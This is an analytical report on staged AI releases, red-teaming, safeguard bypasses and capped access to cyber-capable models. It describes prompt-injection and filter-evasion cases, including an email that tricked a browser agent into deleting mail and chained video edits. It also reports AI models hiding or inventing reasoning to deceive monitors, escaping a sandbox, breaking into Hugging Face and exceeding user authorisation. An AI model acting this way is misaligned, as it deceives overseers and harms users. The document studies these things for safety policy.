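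A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. Most likely, it wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, and launched Fable 5 with strong but imprecise ones. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests. Outside testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

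On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for the company. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Many of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic had an obvious interest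 in this result, though it says it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government.

The government let some American organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models.

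The programme was meant to give defenders a head start, but vetted defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks because of a weakness in the filters on a public version they did not need. They could still use older models, since the order covered only the two new ones.

Anthropic has since loosened the cap by letting security teams apply for one of three levels of access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the latest restricted model, which is open to vetted security teams and biologists. Fable 5.2, the public version, is the same model with more safeguards.

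### What is known about misuse

There is little public evidence on misuse of these models. In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said nobody had told it of a worrying jailbreak that had led to harm. But it wrote this on 12 June, when Fable 5 had been public for three days, and it could speak only about disclosed jailbreaks. A criminal who found one would have kept quiet. The statement therefore provides little evidence about misuse over the following months, or about what the vetted partners' employees did with Mythos.

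Anthropic can look for misuse more easily than outsiders can. By default, it keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to check for abuse. But, like any model host, it cannot see what people do with the answers.

### Google's two-week head start

On 30 September 2026, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model. It withheld the model from the public and gave it first to trusted security experts through its Fairwind Program. Google DeepMind says in *Fairwind Program* that the programme favours defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that the experts could use Argon without its usual guardrails. Google said the model had already found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide.

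Google released Gemini 4 Argon to developers, businesses and consumers on 13 October, 13 days after announcing it. Early reports, such as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), made the initial limit on access look like Glasswing, but Google had already described the model as "rolling out soon". A Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) said Google was trying to regain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays.

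Thirteen days is about how long maintainers took, on average, to patch one serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, and users then have to install the patch. Early access to Argon could therefore have helped defenders fix a few urgent flaws, but not thousands. Slow patching would matter less if the public version's guardrails kept attackers from using its hacking skills, because defenders would then keep an advantage after the release. Judging the defenders' head start therefore requires knowing what the public version can do as well as how long the cap lasts.

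### Why the gap matters more than the level

Anthropic and Google both assumed that defenders gain from getting a model first. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with a mathematical model of a race between an attacker and a defender. The AI developer commits to a choice first and the other two respond to it, which makes this a Stackelberg game.

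1. The developer chooses a window of W weeks. The defender gets the new model immediately, and the attacker gets it after W weeks. If W is zero, the release is public from the start. The developer can also withhold the model from both.
2. The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit. The defender has to find the same flaw, write a patch, test it and publish it.
3. Each side attempts one step a week. An attempt succeeds with a probability κ that depends on the step and on which AI model that side has. Publishing a finished patch always succeeds.
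4. Users install the patch gradually over nine weeks. Until they have all done so, the attacker can keep damaging those who haven't.
5. The developer chooses the window that prevents the most damage after subtracting the cost of delaying its release.

A step with a weekly success probability of κ takes 1/κ weeks on average. With Opus 4.6, Landolt and colleagues put κ at 0.22 for finding a flaw and 0.14 for writing an exploit, so an attacker needs an average of 1/0.22 + 1/0.14, or 11.7, weeks to do both. The times in the table come from adding up their figures for the other steps in the same way. These times don't account for attackers working backwards from a published patch.

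| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit | Defender publishes a patch | Who is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (both use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

When the attacker and the defender both get the better model, both speed up, but the defender falls further behind. This is because the attacker has fewer steps, and its slowest one, writing an exploit, speeds up the most. The defender comes out ahead only when it has the new model and the attacker has the old one, so the gap between their models matters more than how good the models are.

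The full calculation leads to the same conclusion. It measures losses in units of the damage an exploit does in a week when nobody has installed a patch. When both sides moved from GPT-4o, a much older model, to Mythos Preview, attacks became more frequent but the defender's losses barely changed, falling from 13.8 to 13.2. When only the defender had Mythos Preview, its losses fell to 9.5. The best window was 24 weeks.

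#### How much the estimates can bear

Most of the important numbers came from an AI model, GPT-5.1. Landolt and colleagues asked it to play five security experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, gave it benchmark results, and averaged its estimates of κ. They then varied the estimates to reflect how much the five roles disagreed, and a head start remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of the trials. This shows that the result usually holds when the five roles disagree, but the same model played all of them, so they would probably all make the same mistake if GPT-5.1 misjudges how a benchmark score translates into a week's work.

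The evidence for the 168-day window is weaker still. No public data exist on the cost of delay, so the paper sets it at a level that makes the choice of window interesting. The best window also falls to 84 days if attackers and defenders compete over one flaw instead of two. Landolt and colleagues accept that they have identified a strategy and not a precise duration. The paper does base how fast users install patches on real data, an industry average of 63 days to fix a flaw.

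The paper's more useful finding is that writing and testing patches had the most influence on the outcome. Glasswing got stuck at these steps. If Mythos Preview helps defenders find flaws faster, but overworked maintainers write and test patches no faster than before, the defender needs 11.8 weeks on the paper's figures. The attacker, still using Opus 4.6, needs 11.7, so the defender's head start is gone.

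That is a strong argument for using part of a head start to support the people who have to fix the flaws. Anthropic said in June that it would shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them. Many partners also use Mythos Preview to write patches, which helps if someone has time to check them.

### Defenders outside the programme

Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced security tools. About 200 organisations had access to Mythos in June, at most around one in a thousand of that number. Landolt and colleagues' model has a single defender, so it cannot show what happens to those without access.

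Small organisations can still benefit, because they run software that the partners maintain. A clinic that has never heard of Glasswing gets the repair when it updates its browser. This does not help with software the clinic commissioned for itself. Attackers can also use a published patch to work out where the flaw was. Landolt and colleagues cite evidence that the time from a patch to a working exploit has shrunk from days or weeks to hours. A head start for large companies could therefore put organisations that update slowly in more danger for a while, although leaving the flaw unpatched would probably be worse in the long run.

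The choice of who gets access is harder to defend. Anthropic declined to name its new partners, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). A Financial Times report cited in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* said they were in countries friendly to the United States, such as France, Japan and Australia. Google opened Fairwind to government agencies, security companies and a trusted group of its own cloud customers (Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*), but a hospital that uses another company's cloud may be just as important to protect.

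Somebody has to choose who gets early access, because attackers would get it too if it were open to everyone, and they could use a list of partners to decide whom to rob. Neither reason requires the developer to choose alone. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run such work. Anthropic's application system is fairer than invitations, but the company still decides who qualifies.

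### When rivals catch up

A head start lasts only until attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. The substitutes objection therefore applies here too, but it is weaker than it was for voice cloning, because a few months are enough to fix some flaws permanently.

Google took less time on at least one measure. By September, its Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber had outscored a Claude Mythos model on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in code (SC Media's *Google launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber*). Google also restricted its model to Fairwind members, so attackers did not immediately get access to it. Anthropic's own cheaper models were catching up too. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on a test of simulated cyberattacks, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. A developer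 that caps access only to its strongest model will soon be selling the same abilities in a cheaper one, and has to put safeguards on that model too.

Landolt and colleagues do not model rival developers. In their game the attacker stays one generation behind for as long as the developer likes, which makes a long window look better than it is. If a rival will release a comparable model without safeguards in three months, defenders gain little from a promise of six months' exclusive access. They would do better to use the three months to work on the software that most people depend on.

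### Keeping a model inside the company

By November, some people at the leading companies thought even a cap might not be enough. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026) cites an Axios report of a debate at Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere over whether to stop releasing future frontier models to the public. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release their most advanced internal models safely. Researchers said that some of these models had hidden their reasoning or invented false reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them.

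That is a different danger from the one Glasswing addressed. Vetting users protects against criminals misusing a model, but does little if the model itself misleads honest users. Releasing such a model would spread the problem to more places, which is a good reason to wait.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A company's own staff may give a model more freedom than a customer would, including access to the company's code and computers. A long-running OpenAI model escaped its restricted environment during internal use. Thieves can also steal an unreleased model, and outsiders are less likely to notice a problem with a model they can't test.

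The report mentions a compromise in which companies sell products for particular kinds of work without giving customers the model's full power. This would keep some of the benefits, but the companies would still run the full model internally and need to control it there.

Keeping a model entirely internal also denies defenders a head start. In Landolt and colleagues' model, withholding Mythos Preview from both sides leaves the attacker 1.5 weeks ahead. A company that finds its new model is unusually good at breaking into software could still use it to find flaws in other people's code and report them, as Anthropic did before it announced Glasswing. If it doesn't report them, the flaws will still be there when a rival releases a similar model.

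## Testing by red teams before release: speech, video and computer-using agents

Before releasing a model, a company can have a red team attack it. The company can then fix the weaknesses the team finds and use the results to decide whether to release the model.

OpenAI and Anthropic have used red teams to test a talking chatbot, a video generator and an agent that operates a web browser. The companies have since released all three to the public, so the testers' findings can be compared with what happened later.

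### How a red team works on a new modality

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes the company's procedure for the model's speech and says that outside testers worked on the model from early March to late June 2024.

OpenAI recruited more than 100 testers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in fields such as law, linguistics and child safety. Variety matters more for speech than for text, because people differ in accent as well as vocabulary. For example, the testers noticed that the model sometimes spoke non-English languages with a foreign accent, which an English-speaking team could easily have missed.

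The testers then needed a list of harms to look for. Nobody had incident reports for a product like this, so OpenAI built on its earlier work with text and images. It asked the testers to concentrate on what speech added, such as the ability to copy a voice, recognise a speaker or guess from an accent where someone grew up. OpenAI also asked them to explore the model's abilities without looking for a particular harm, which is a developer's best chance of finding a danger that isn't on the list.

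Testing began while the model was still in development, which left time to retrain it.

| Phase | Outside testers | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early versions that handled speech and text, one exchange at a time |
| 2 | 30 | Versions with the first safeguards, which also accepted images, in single exchanges and longer conversations |
| 3 | 65 | Improved safeguards, in longer conversations |
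| 4 | 65 | Near-final versions, in live conversations through the iPhone app |

A tester's finding is usually a single conversation, but the developer needs many similar requests and a rule for grading the answers to check whether a fix has worked. OpenAI built several such tests from the red team's conversations. It also converted its existing text tests into speech with Voice Engine, its voice-cloning model.

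Converting the tests to synthetic speech saved a lot of work, but OpenAI acknowledged that the converted tests might not represent the background noise, unusual intonation and people talking over one another in real conversations. It had also seen anecdotal evidence that the safeguards weakened when the sound was poor or someone interrupted the model, so the tests were least informative about the conditions in which the safeguards seemed weakest.

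OpenAI repeated the tests after making fixes. An early version correctly refused 83% of requests to identify a speaker by voice, and the released version refused 98%. OpenAI also tested requests that the model should answer, such as naming the author of a famous quotation, and the share it handled correctly rose from 70% to 83%. A developer needs both measurements, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first.

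### Why a finding is not a rate

If a weakness appears in one of every 1,000 differently worded requests, a tester who tries 1,000 wordings has a 63% chance of finding it. A tester who finds it will report that the model can misbehave, but the report might look the same if the weakness appeared every time. Testers are supposed to be persistent, so their success rate probably exaggerates how often ordinary users will run into a problem. It may still understate what a criminal with months to try could achieve.

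The earlier formula for expected harm includes P, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and N, the number of attempts. A red team provides some evidence about P but almost none about N.

### Voice imitation in GPT-4o

During testing, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI had expected people to request impersonations, much as it had with Voice Engine, but the model produced these by accident, in what could have been ordinary conversations.

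OpenAI responded by training the model to use a few preset voices and building a separate classifier that checks the speech as the model generates it and ends the conversation if the voice doesn't match the preset one. In the company's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the preset voice. It also ended some conversations unnecessarily, particularly in languages other than English.

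OpenAI described unintended imitation as a remaining weakness and did not claim to have fixed it in the model itself. By 2026, the company's next voice model did better. Red teams found that it followed the rules on voice cloning and impersonation even with its external safeguards switched off.

Red-teaming is most useful for problems like this one. Testers could hear the problem as soon as it occurred, and it did not depend on who the user was, so a small group could find it and OpenAI could check each fix by listening to more speech.

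### An early warning about attachment

During testing, some people also spoke to GPT-4o as if they had formed a bond with it. One said, "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these remarks seemed harmless but wanted to know what would happen with more varied users over longer periods. It suspected that a human-sounding voice might increase the risk of emotional reliance, in which someone depends on a chatbot at the expense of other people or their own well-being.

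Before release, OpenAI responded to the finding on voice imitation with a classifier and a numerical test, but for emotional reliance it announced only that it would do more research.

The research soon cast doubt on the part about voice. The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Voice mode made no difference, which surprised the researchers. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes.

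That result does not prove that heavy use caused the harm, since lonely or troubled people may talk to a chatbot more. The study also lasted only a month, but it is the best available comparison of voice and text, and it gives no reason to blame voice for problems that also occur in text.

### OpenAI's figures on distress and attachment

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the first estimates of how many users showed signs of serious distress or attachment. The estimates are shares of weekly users and of messages. Platformer, a technology newsletter, used ChatGPT's total of more than 800 million weekly users to convert the user shares into numbers of people.

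| Possible sign in a conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate number of people a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

These rates measure warning signs, not harm caused by ChatGPT. Many of these people would have been ill or suicidal without a chatbot, and some appear in more than one row. OpenAI warned that small changes in how it detects such rare conversations could change the results a lot. It did not separate voice from text, so the figures cannot show whether its original suspicion about speech was right.

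These figures help to explain why a red team could not have measured the problem. If 0.15% of people become unusually attached in a given week, a random group of 100 testers has a 14% chance of including at least one of them. The month-long study, with 981 participants, would have included one or two. Red teamers are also paid to attack the chatbot, so they are probably less likely than most people to confide in it.

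Even so, the testers had noticed the possibility of emotional reliance, and OpenAI could have built a test for it without knowing how common it was. The company did not add emotional reliance to its standard pre-release tests until October 2025, more than fourteen months after the first warning.

In the new test, OpenAI scored its August 2025 model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, and only 50% of the responses complied with its rules. The updated model, released on 3 October, scored 97%. OpenAI had picked conversations likely to go wrong, so the failure rate across all real conversations in August was certainly lower than 50%. But the company made most of the improvement in seven weeks, which suggests it could have made some of it much sooner.

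The 97% figure probably overstates the model's performance, because the company wrote the rules, trained the model to follow them and then graded the answers by the same rules. When clinicians judged the answers, they found 42% fewer undesirable responses than from GPT-4o. The two results don't conflict, because the clinicians' figure measures improvement over an older model, but it allows for a higher failure rate than the 97% suggests.

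### GPT-Live and the use of real recordings

When OpenAI released GPT-Live, its next generation of voice models, in July 2026, it could draw on two years of spoken conversations. GPT-Live can listen and speak at the same time, whereas GPT-4o's voice mode had to wait for the user to finish. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), more than 150 million people a week were already talking to ChatGPT, including those who only dictated text.

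OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes two sets of spoken tests. One uses recordings of conversations that the previous voice models had handled badly, from users who agreed to share them. The other uses synthetic speech to cover situations too rare to find in the recordings. OpenAI found that failures in the real conversations were often subtler, because people were more ambiguous, spoke for longer and were more persistent. It could not have made the set of real recordings for GPT-4o, because nobody had yet used the product.

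The red team first tested a version of GPT-Live that had no safety training, then did two more rounds of testing as OpenAI added safeguards. It found that sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm needed the most work. Because GPT-Live speaks continuously, OpenAI also had to make the safeguards work mid-sentence. The safeguards can steer the model towards a safer answer, play a spoken warning, show crisis line details or end the call.

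On the recorded conversations, GPT-Live-1 generally did as well as the older model or better. Among the red team's priorities, it did worse only on emotional reliance, scoring 0.82 compared with the older model's 0.88. OpenAI called this a slight regression that was not statistically significant.

If a score of 1 means that every answer was acceptable, the share of bad answers rose by half, from 12% to 18%. With independent samples, a test would need about 550 conversations per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. The difference may therefore have been statistically insignificant only because the test was small. The conversations should also have favoured the new model, since OpenAI had picked them for the old model's failures. Given how long the company had known about emotional reliance, it should have run a larger test before deciding that the difference did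 not matter.

OpenAI promised long-term monitoring of emotional reliance after the launch. If it publishes separate results for spoken conversations, they could provide the voice-specific rate missing from its 2025 figures. The announcement does not mention any rate of reliance at which the company would restrict the product.

### Sora's testers and artists

Video generators pose an additional difficulty because someone can build a harmful video through several harmless-looking steps. In February 2024, OpenAI announced Sora, which makes short videos from text. *Skapa video från text*, the Swedish version of the announcement, says that red teams and some artists, designers and film-makers would get access first.

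Red teams tested Sora, OpenAI's video generator, without its product safeguards in early 2024, and tested a more complete version from September to December. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) reports that the later testers worked in nine countries and examined more than 15,000 generated videos. They found that the filters against sexual content were weaker when a request had a medical, science-fiction or fantasy setting. They also used metaphors to suggest things they could not ask for directly.

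Some of the red teamers' methods relied on Sora's editing tools. A tester would generate several videos, choose the most worrying one and upload it as the starting point for the next round. This produced forbidden content that no single request could have produced. A filter that judges each request separately might let every step through.

OpenAI added filters, adjusted their thresholds, and applied stricter rules to uploads that showed people. In a later test with about 200 requests for nudity or suggestive content, the safeguards stopped 97.6% and let about five through. Another classifier failed to recognise 34 of 1,589 realistic images of children.

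The more than 300 artists were trying to do creative work, and they made over 500,000 requests in nine months, far more than the red team. They complained that visible watermarks got in the way, so OpenAI let paying users download videos without one, though it kept a hidden record of each video's origin. The artists' feedback was useful, but because they had little reason to deceive anyone, they were poor judges of how much a visible watermark was worth to everybody else. OpenAI put a moving watermark on downloads from Sora's successor.

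Sora went on sale in December 2024 with a partial hold as well. OpenAI limited it to adults and restricted uploads of people's faces.

### Sora 2 and dead public figures

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, by invitation, with a video-sharing app. The *Sora 2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) said the product would not generate public figures from text and would block all real people except those who had agreed to appear. OpenAI's testers had examined the use of people's likenesses, among other things, and the company turned their attacks into thousands of test requests.

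| Type of forbidden video | Share that the safeguards blocked |
|---|---|
| Sexual content, without a real person's likeness | 96.0% |
| Sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 98.4% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% |
| Forbidden political persuasion | 95.5% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% |

Within about a week of the Sora app's release, people were sharing AI-generated videos of dead public figures. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025) describes clips of Michael Jackson doing stand-up comedy and Martin Luther King Jr. stumbling through a speech. Robin Williams's daughter publicly asked people to stop sending her videos of her father. George Carlin's daughter said she was getting emails about such videos every day.

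OpenAI told Axios that there were strong free-speech interests in letting people depict historical figures. It allowed representatives of recently deceased people to ask for them to be excluded, but did not define "recently". On 16 October, it paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained (Valinsky, 2025, *OpenAI's Sora bans Martin Luther King Jr. deepfakes after his family complained*). AP (2026) later wrote that OpenAI had cracked down on such videos only after an outcry from families and an actors' union.

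It would be unfair to blame the red team for Sora 2's videos of dead public figures. OpenAI defended the videos as a matter of principle, so it had probably chosen to allow them. The families objected to OpenAI's rules, which the tests took as given when measuring how well Sora 2 enforced them. None of the published test categories covered dead public figures, but even a perfect test would not have prevented the videos if OpenAI's policy permitted them. The system card does not mention whether any tester objected.

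OpenAI has since closed Sora. It announced the decision on 24 March 2026, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 26 April as the last day of the website and app and 24 September as the last day of the developers' version. A spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) attributed the closure to the company's focus and its growing need for computing power, and said the researchers would keep working on simulating the physical world for robotics. The closure is therefore not good evidence that OpenAI found the harm from Sora unacceptable, though the complaints may have contributed.

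### Anthropic's browser agent

A browser agent can do harm without producing offensive content, because it reads web pages and emails, clicks buttons and fills in forms using the user's accounts. The main danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in what the agent reads.

In August 2025, Anthropic began a pilot of a computer-using agent, an extension for the Chrome browser, with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports that red-teamers had first tested the agent on 123 cases based on 29 kinds of attack. In one case, an email that appeared to come from the user's employer said that messages needed to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking.

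Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time before Anthropic added its new safeguards and 11.2% afterwards. If every case counted equally, the number of successful cases fell from about 29 to about 14. Testers ran the agent in a mode where it seldom asked for permission, so a user who approved each step should have been safer. In a smaller set of attacks designed for browsers, such as instructions in invisible form fields, the success rate fell from 35.7% to zero.

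Anthropic did not consider 11.2% good enough for a general release, but it released the agent to a capped number of users because internal tests could not reproduce the sites people visit or the attacks they would meet there. It blocked the agent from financial sites and other risky categories, and looked for users whose work was not safety-critical.

Anthropic also said that 11.2% was better than the rate for its existing computer-use tool, which it had offered to developers since 2024 based on its argument for releasing weak agents early. The red team had therefore found a serious problem with a product already on offer, but Anthropic held back only the successor in response to the new tests.

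#### What the newer results mean

In November 2025, Anthropic extended the browser agent to all Max subscribers, citing improved defences. By 2026, it was offering the agent on every paid plan. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports the following results.

| Test in 2026 | Model and safeguards | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The test developed for the pilot | Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5, without extra safeguards | 0% |
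| A harder test | Opus 4.5, without extra safeguards | 17.6% |
| A harder test | Opus 4.5, with the best safeguards of November 2025 | 16.7% |
| A harder test | Opus 5, without extra safeguards | 3.8% |
| A harder test | Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, with the newest safeguards | 0% |
| A harder test | Fable 5, with the newest safeguards | 0.3% |

The rates for the harder test count only attacks that the agent encountered. Anthropic had also changed the grader and the software that ran the models, so the fall from 11.2% to zero on the original test is not an exact measure of progress. The fall still clearly shows progress, and the company was right to retire a test on which every attack now failed.

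The two results for Opus 4.5 show how much a low attack success rate depends on the attacks in the test. The extra safeguards from November 2025 made very little difference against the stronger attacks. Anthropic had widened access that month partly because its defences had improved. It may have collected the newer attacks because they worked, so the results don't show that users were in serious danger in 2025.

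A test in which no attack succeeds does not guarantee safety either. By the rule of three, if a red team tries 300 attacks and none succeeds, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be 1%. Attackers also have a reason to invent new kinds of attack. Anthropic accepts that prompt injection is a "moving target", and its *Use Claude in Chrome safely* still warns customers of inherent risks.

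The company also gave the agent more freedom because its defences had improved. Claude can now approve its own actions when a classifier judges them safe and consistent with the user's request, unless the user switches this off. An agent that resists more attacks may still cause as much harm in total, or more, if it acts more often, for more people and without asking.

#### Harm from agents in use

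Anthropic gives success rates for staged attacks but does not count real attacks on its users. It says that some of the attacks it uses in training come from real-world monitoring, which suggests that it has found some real attacks. People will probably notice if an agent deletes their emails or buys something, but they may never notice if it copies their emails to a stranger. Even a complete record of complaints would therefore miss some of the worst cases.

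There is less evidence about personal agents, which work through many of a person's accounts and can act without a new request each time. Fortune reported that on 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its version, Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, after launching it on more expensive plans in September. That is too recent for a base rate to be known. Agents have exceeded their instructions, however. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI has disclosed that its agents accessed American and Australian government websites in ways the company had not intended.

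### Harms that take months or fall on other people

Red teams usually work in short sessions, so critics can reasonably object that they will miss harms that build up slowly. The history of emotional reliance supports this objection. So does OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, published after ChatGPT had been public for years, which lists long conversations among the situations in which the company's safeguards could fall short. In the first phase of GPT-4o's red-teaming, testers had only single exchanges with the model.

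Developers can test a model's effects on users over a longer period. For GPT-4o, OpenAI ran an experiment on political persuasion with more than 3,800 people. Clips of the model's voice changed opinions 78% as much as clips of a human voice, and conversations with the model had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person. When OpenAI surveyed the participants again a week later, the effect of the conversations had almost disappeared. OpenAI could have used a similar follow-up before release, after a longer interval, to measure users' attachment to the model.

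A developer can also test long conversations directly. By October 2025, OpenAI had built a set of such conversations from real situations in which the model was especially likely to fail, and estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable.

Some harms develop over years, and no company will test a chatbot for that long before releasing it. A developer has to measure these harms after release, while access is still limited enough that it can contain a mistake.

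Harms to people who do not use the product need a remedy other than more red-team testing. Robin Williams's daughter did not have to use Sora to be hurt by it, and more testing by people trying to evade its filters would not have represented her interests. OpenAI could have asked a few families and estates about its policy on depicting the dead before the launch. This would have cost very little and might have changed the policy.

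### GPT-6.1 Astra and the company's own pass mark

The developer usually decides how good the results must be, so it can choose easier tests, lower the standard or release a product that scored badly. The published scores for Sora 2 don't come with a required minimum, so a reader cannot tell whether 95.1% for violence passed comfortably or barely.

OpenAI's rules have been firmer for catastrophic risks. Under the policy that applied to GPT-4o, the company could not deploy a model rated "high" until safeguards brought the rating to "medium". OpenAI also registered thresholds for its persuasion tests in advance. GPT-4o's text just crossed into the medium range, because its articles and chatbots beat professional writing in three of twelve comparisons, while its voice stayed in the low range. A threshold set before a test is much more convincing than one chosen afterwards, but OpenAI had no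 thresholds for emotional reliance or the use of dead people's likenesses.

In September 2026, test results stopped a release. OpenAI had planned an October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company had scrapped the release after its researchers raised concerns. OpenAI confirmed this on 28 September.

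The model's faults were in its own behaviour, not in its potential for criminal use. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that it showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what a user had asked for without checking first. According to IANS, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short in staying within its authorisation and in how it described its work to the user.

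Tests are better suited to finding faults like these than to predicting misuse. A developer can give an agent thousands of tasks and compare its actions with its instructions, and its report with what it did. The developer does not have to guess how many people will try to abuse the agent, because the fault can appear when an honest user asks for ordinary work.

The decision is good evidence that a company will sometimes reject its own product. However, the commercial cost was fairly low, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and customers still had a recent model. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in November, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. A company would find it harder to cancel its first product in a new modality while rivals were already selling theirs.

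Outsiders also learned about this case because the model failed. They cannot easily tell how many other models barely passed, or whether the company would have accepted the same results under more pressure. An evaluator with access to the results and no stake in the launch could check both.

### Tests that cause damage

A red team testing speech or video can delete the output, but an agent may act on the outside world before anyone stops it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, as the independent evaluator METR reported the following month.

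If the most capable agents seem too dangerous to test, it makes more sense to change how the tests run than to skip them. A company that skipped them would still be using the agent internally or selling it, with less idea of what it could do. Developers can start with weaker versions and fewer tools, cut off internet access, and have someone watch who can stop the test at once. These precautions make the tests less realistic, since an agent with no internet connection can't show how it would behave with one. The developer then has to add access gradually, and should treat each addition as a small release, because an agent that escapes could harm people outside the company.

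## Rules for widening, ending or reversing a release

A developer that adds access gradually has to decide at each step whether to expand it further, leave it unchanged or reduce it. It should write the rules for these decisions before launch, because afterwards it will have customers, revenue and a team that has spent a year on the product, which make stopping harder.

### What an exit condition needs

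An exit condition is a finding or date, stated in advance, that ends a hold, widens a cap or withdraws a release. OpenAI's 2024 call for a consent check on voice cloning was close to an exit condition, but it didn't set a pass mark or deadline, or say who would judge the result. In a complete version, red teams might attack the check with 1,000 faked recordings before 1 June. If no more than five got through, the head of safety would open the tool to 5,000 customers. Otherwise the hold would continue and the red teams would try again in September.

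The plan also has to cover what happens if nobody has run the test by 1 June. For a hosted product whose harms are limited and repairable, releasing it under a very small cap is usually better than waiting another three months, which would reveal little. For open weights, the hold should continue.

Anthropic has set at least one goal of this kind for its own safety work. In February 2026 it committed to building an internal method of bypassing its chemical and biological weapons filters by 1 January 2027. The method had to work at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with bounties it had run between April and September, and met the goal on 6 October. Anthropic judged its own success, but the comparison with outsiders left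 it less room to be lenient.

A company that sets its own deadlines can also miss them or relax them. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of safety tests three days after its three-month limit. It then extended the limit to six months, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. The delay was trivial and the explanation is plausible.

### Why open-ended holds last or collapse

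A manager may be blamed for any harm that follows the end of a hold, but few people will blame them for the benefits others miss while it continues. A hold also produces little evidence about how people would use the product, so the case for ending it may be no stronger after a year. OpenAI's long hold on Voice Engine may be an example.

Pressure to end a hold usually comes from competitors. Once a rival launches, the company can see the customers it is losing, and without a written standard its safety staff have little to cite in favor of continuing the hold. A rival's launch is a good reason to review a hold, since Commey's model implies that a delay achieves less once substitutes exist, but it is not evidence that the withheld product is safe.

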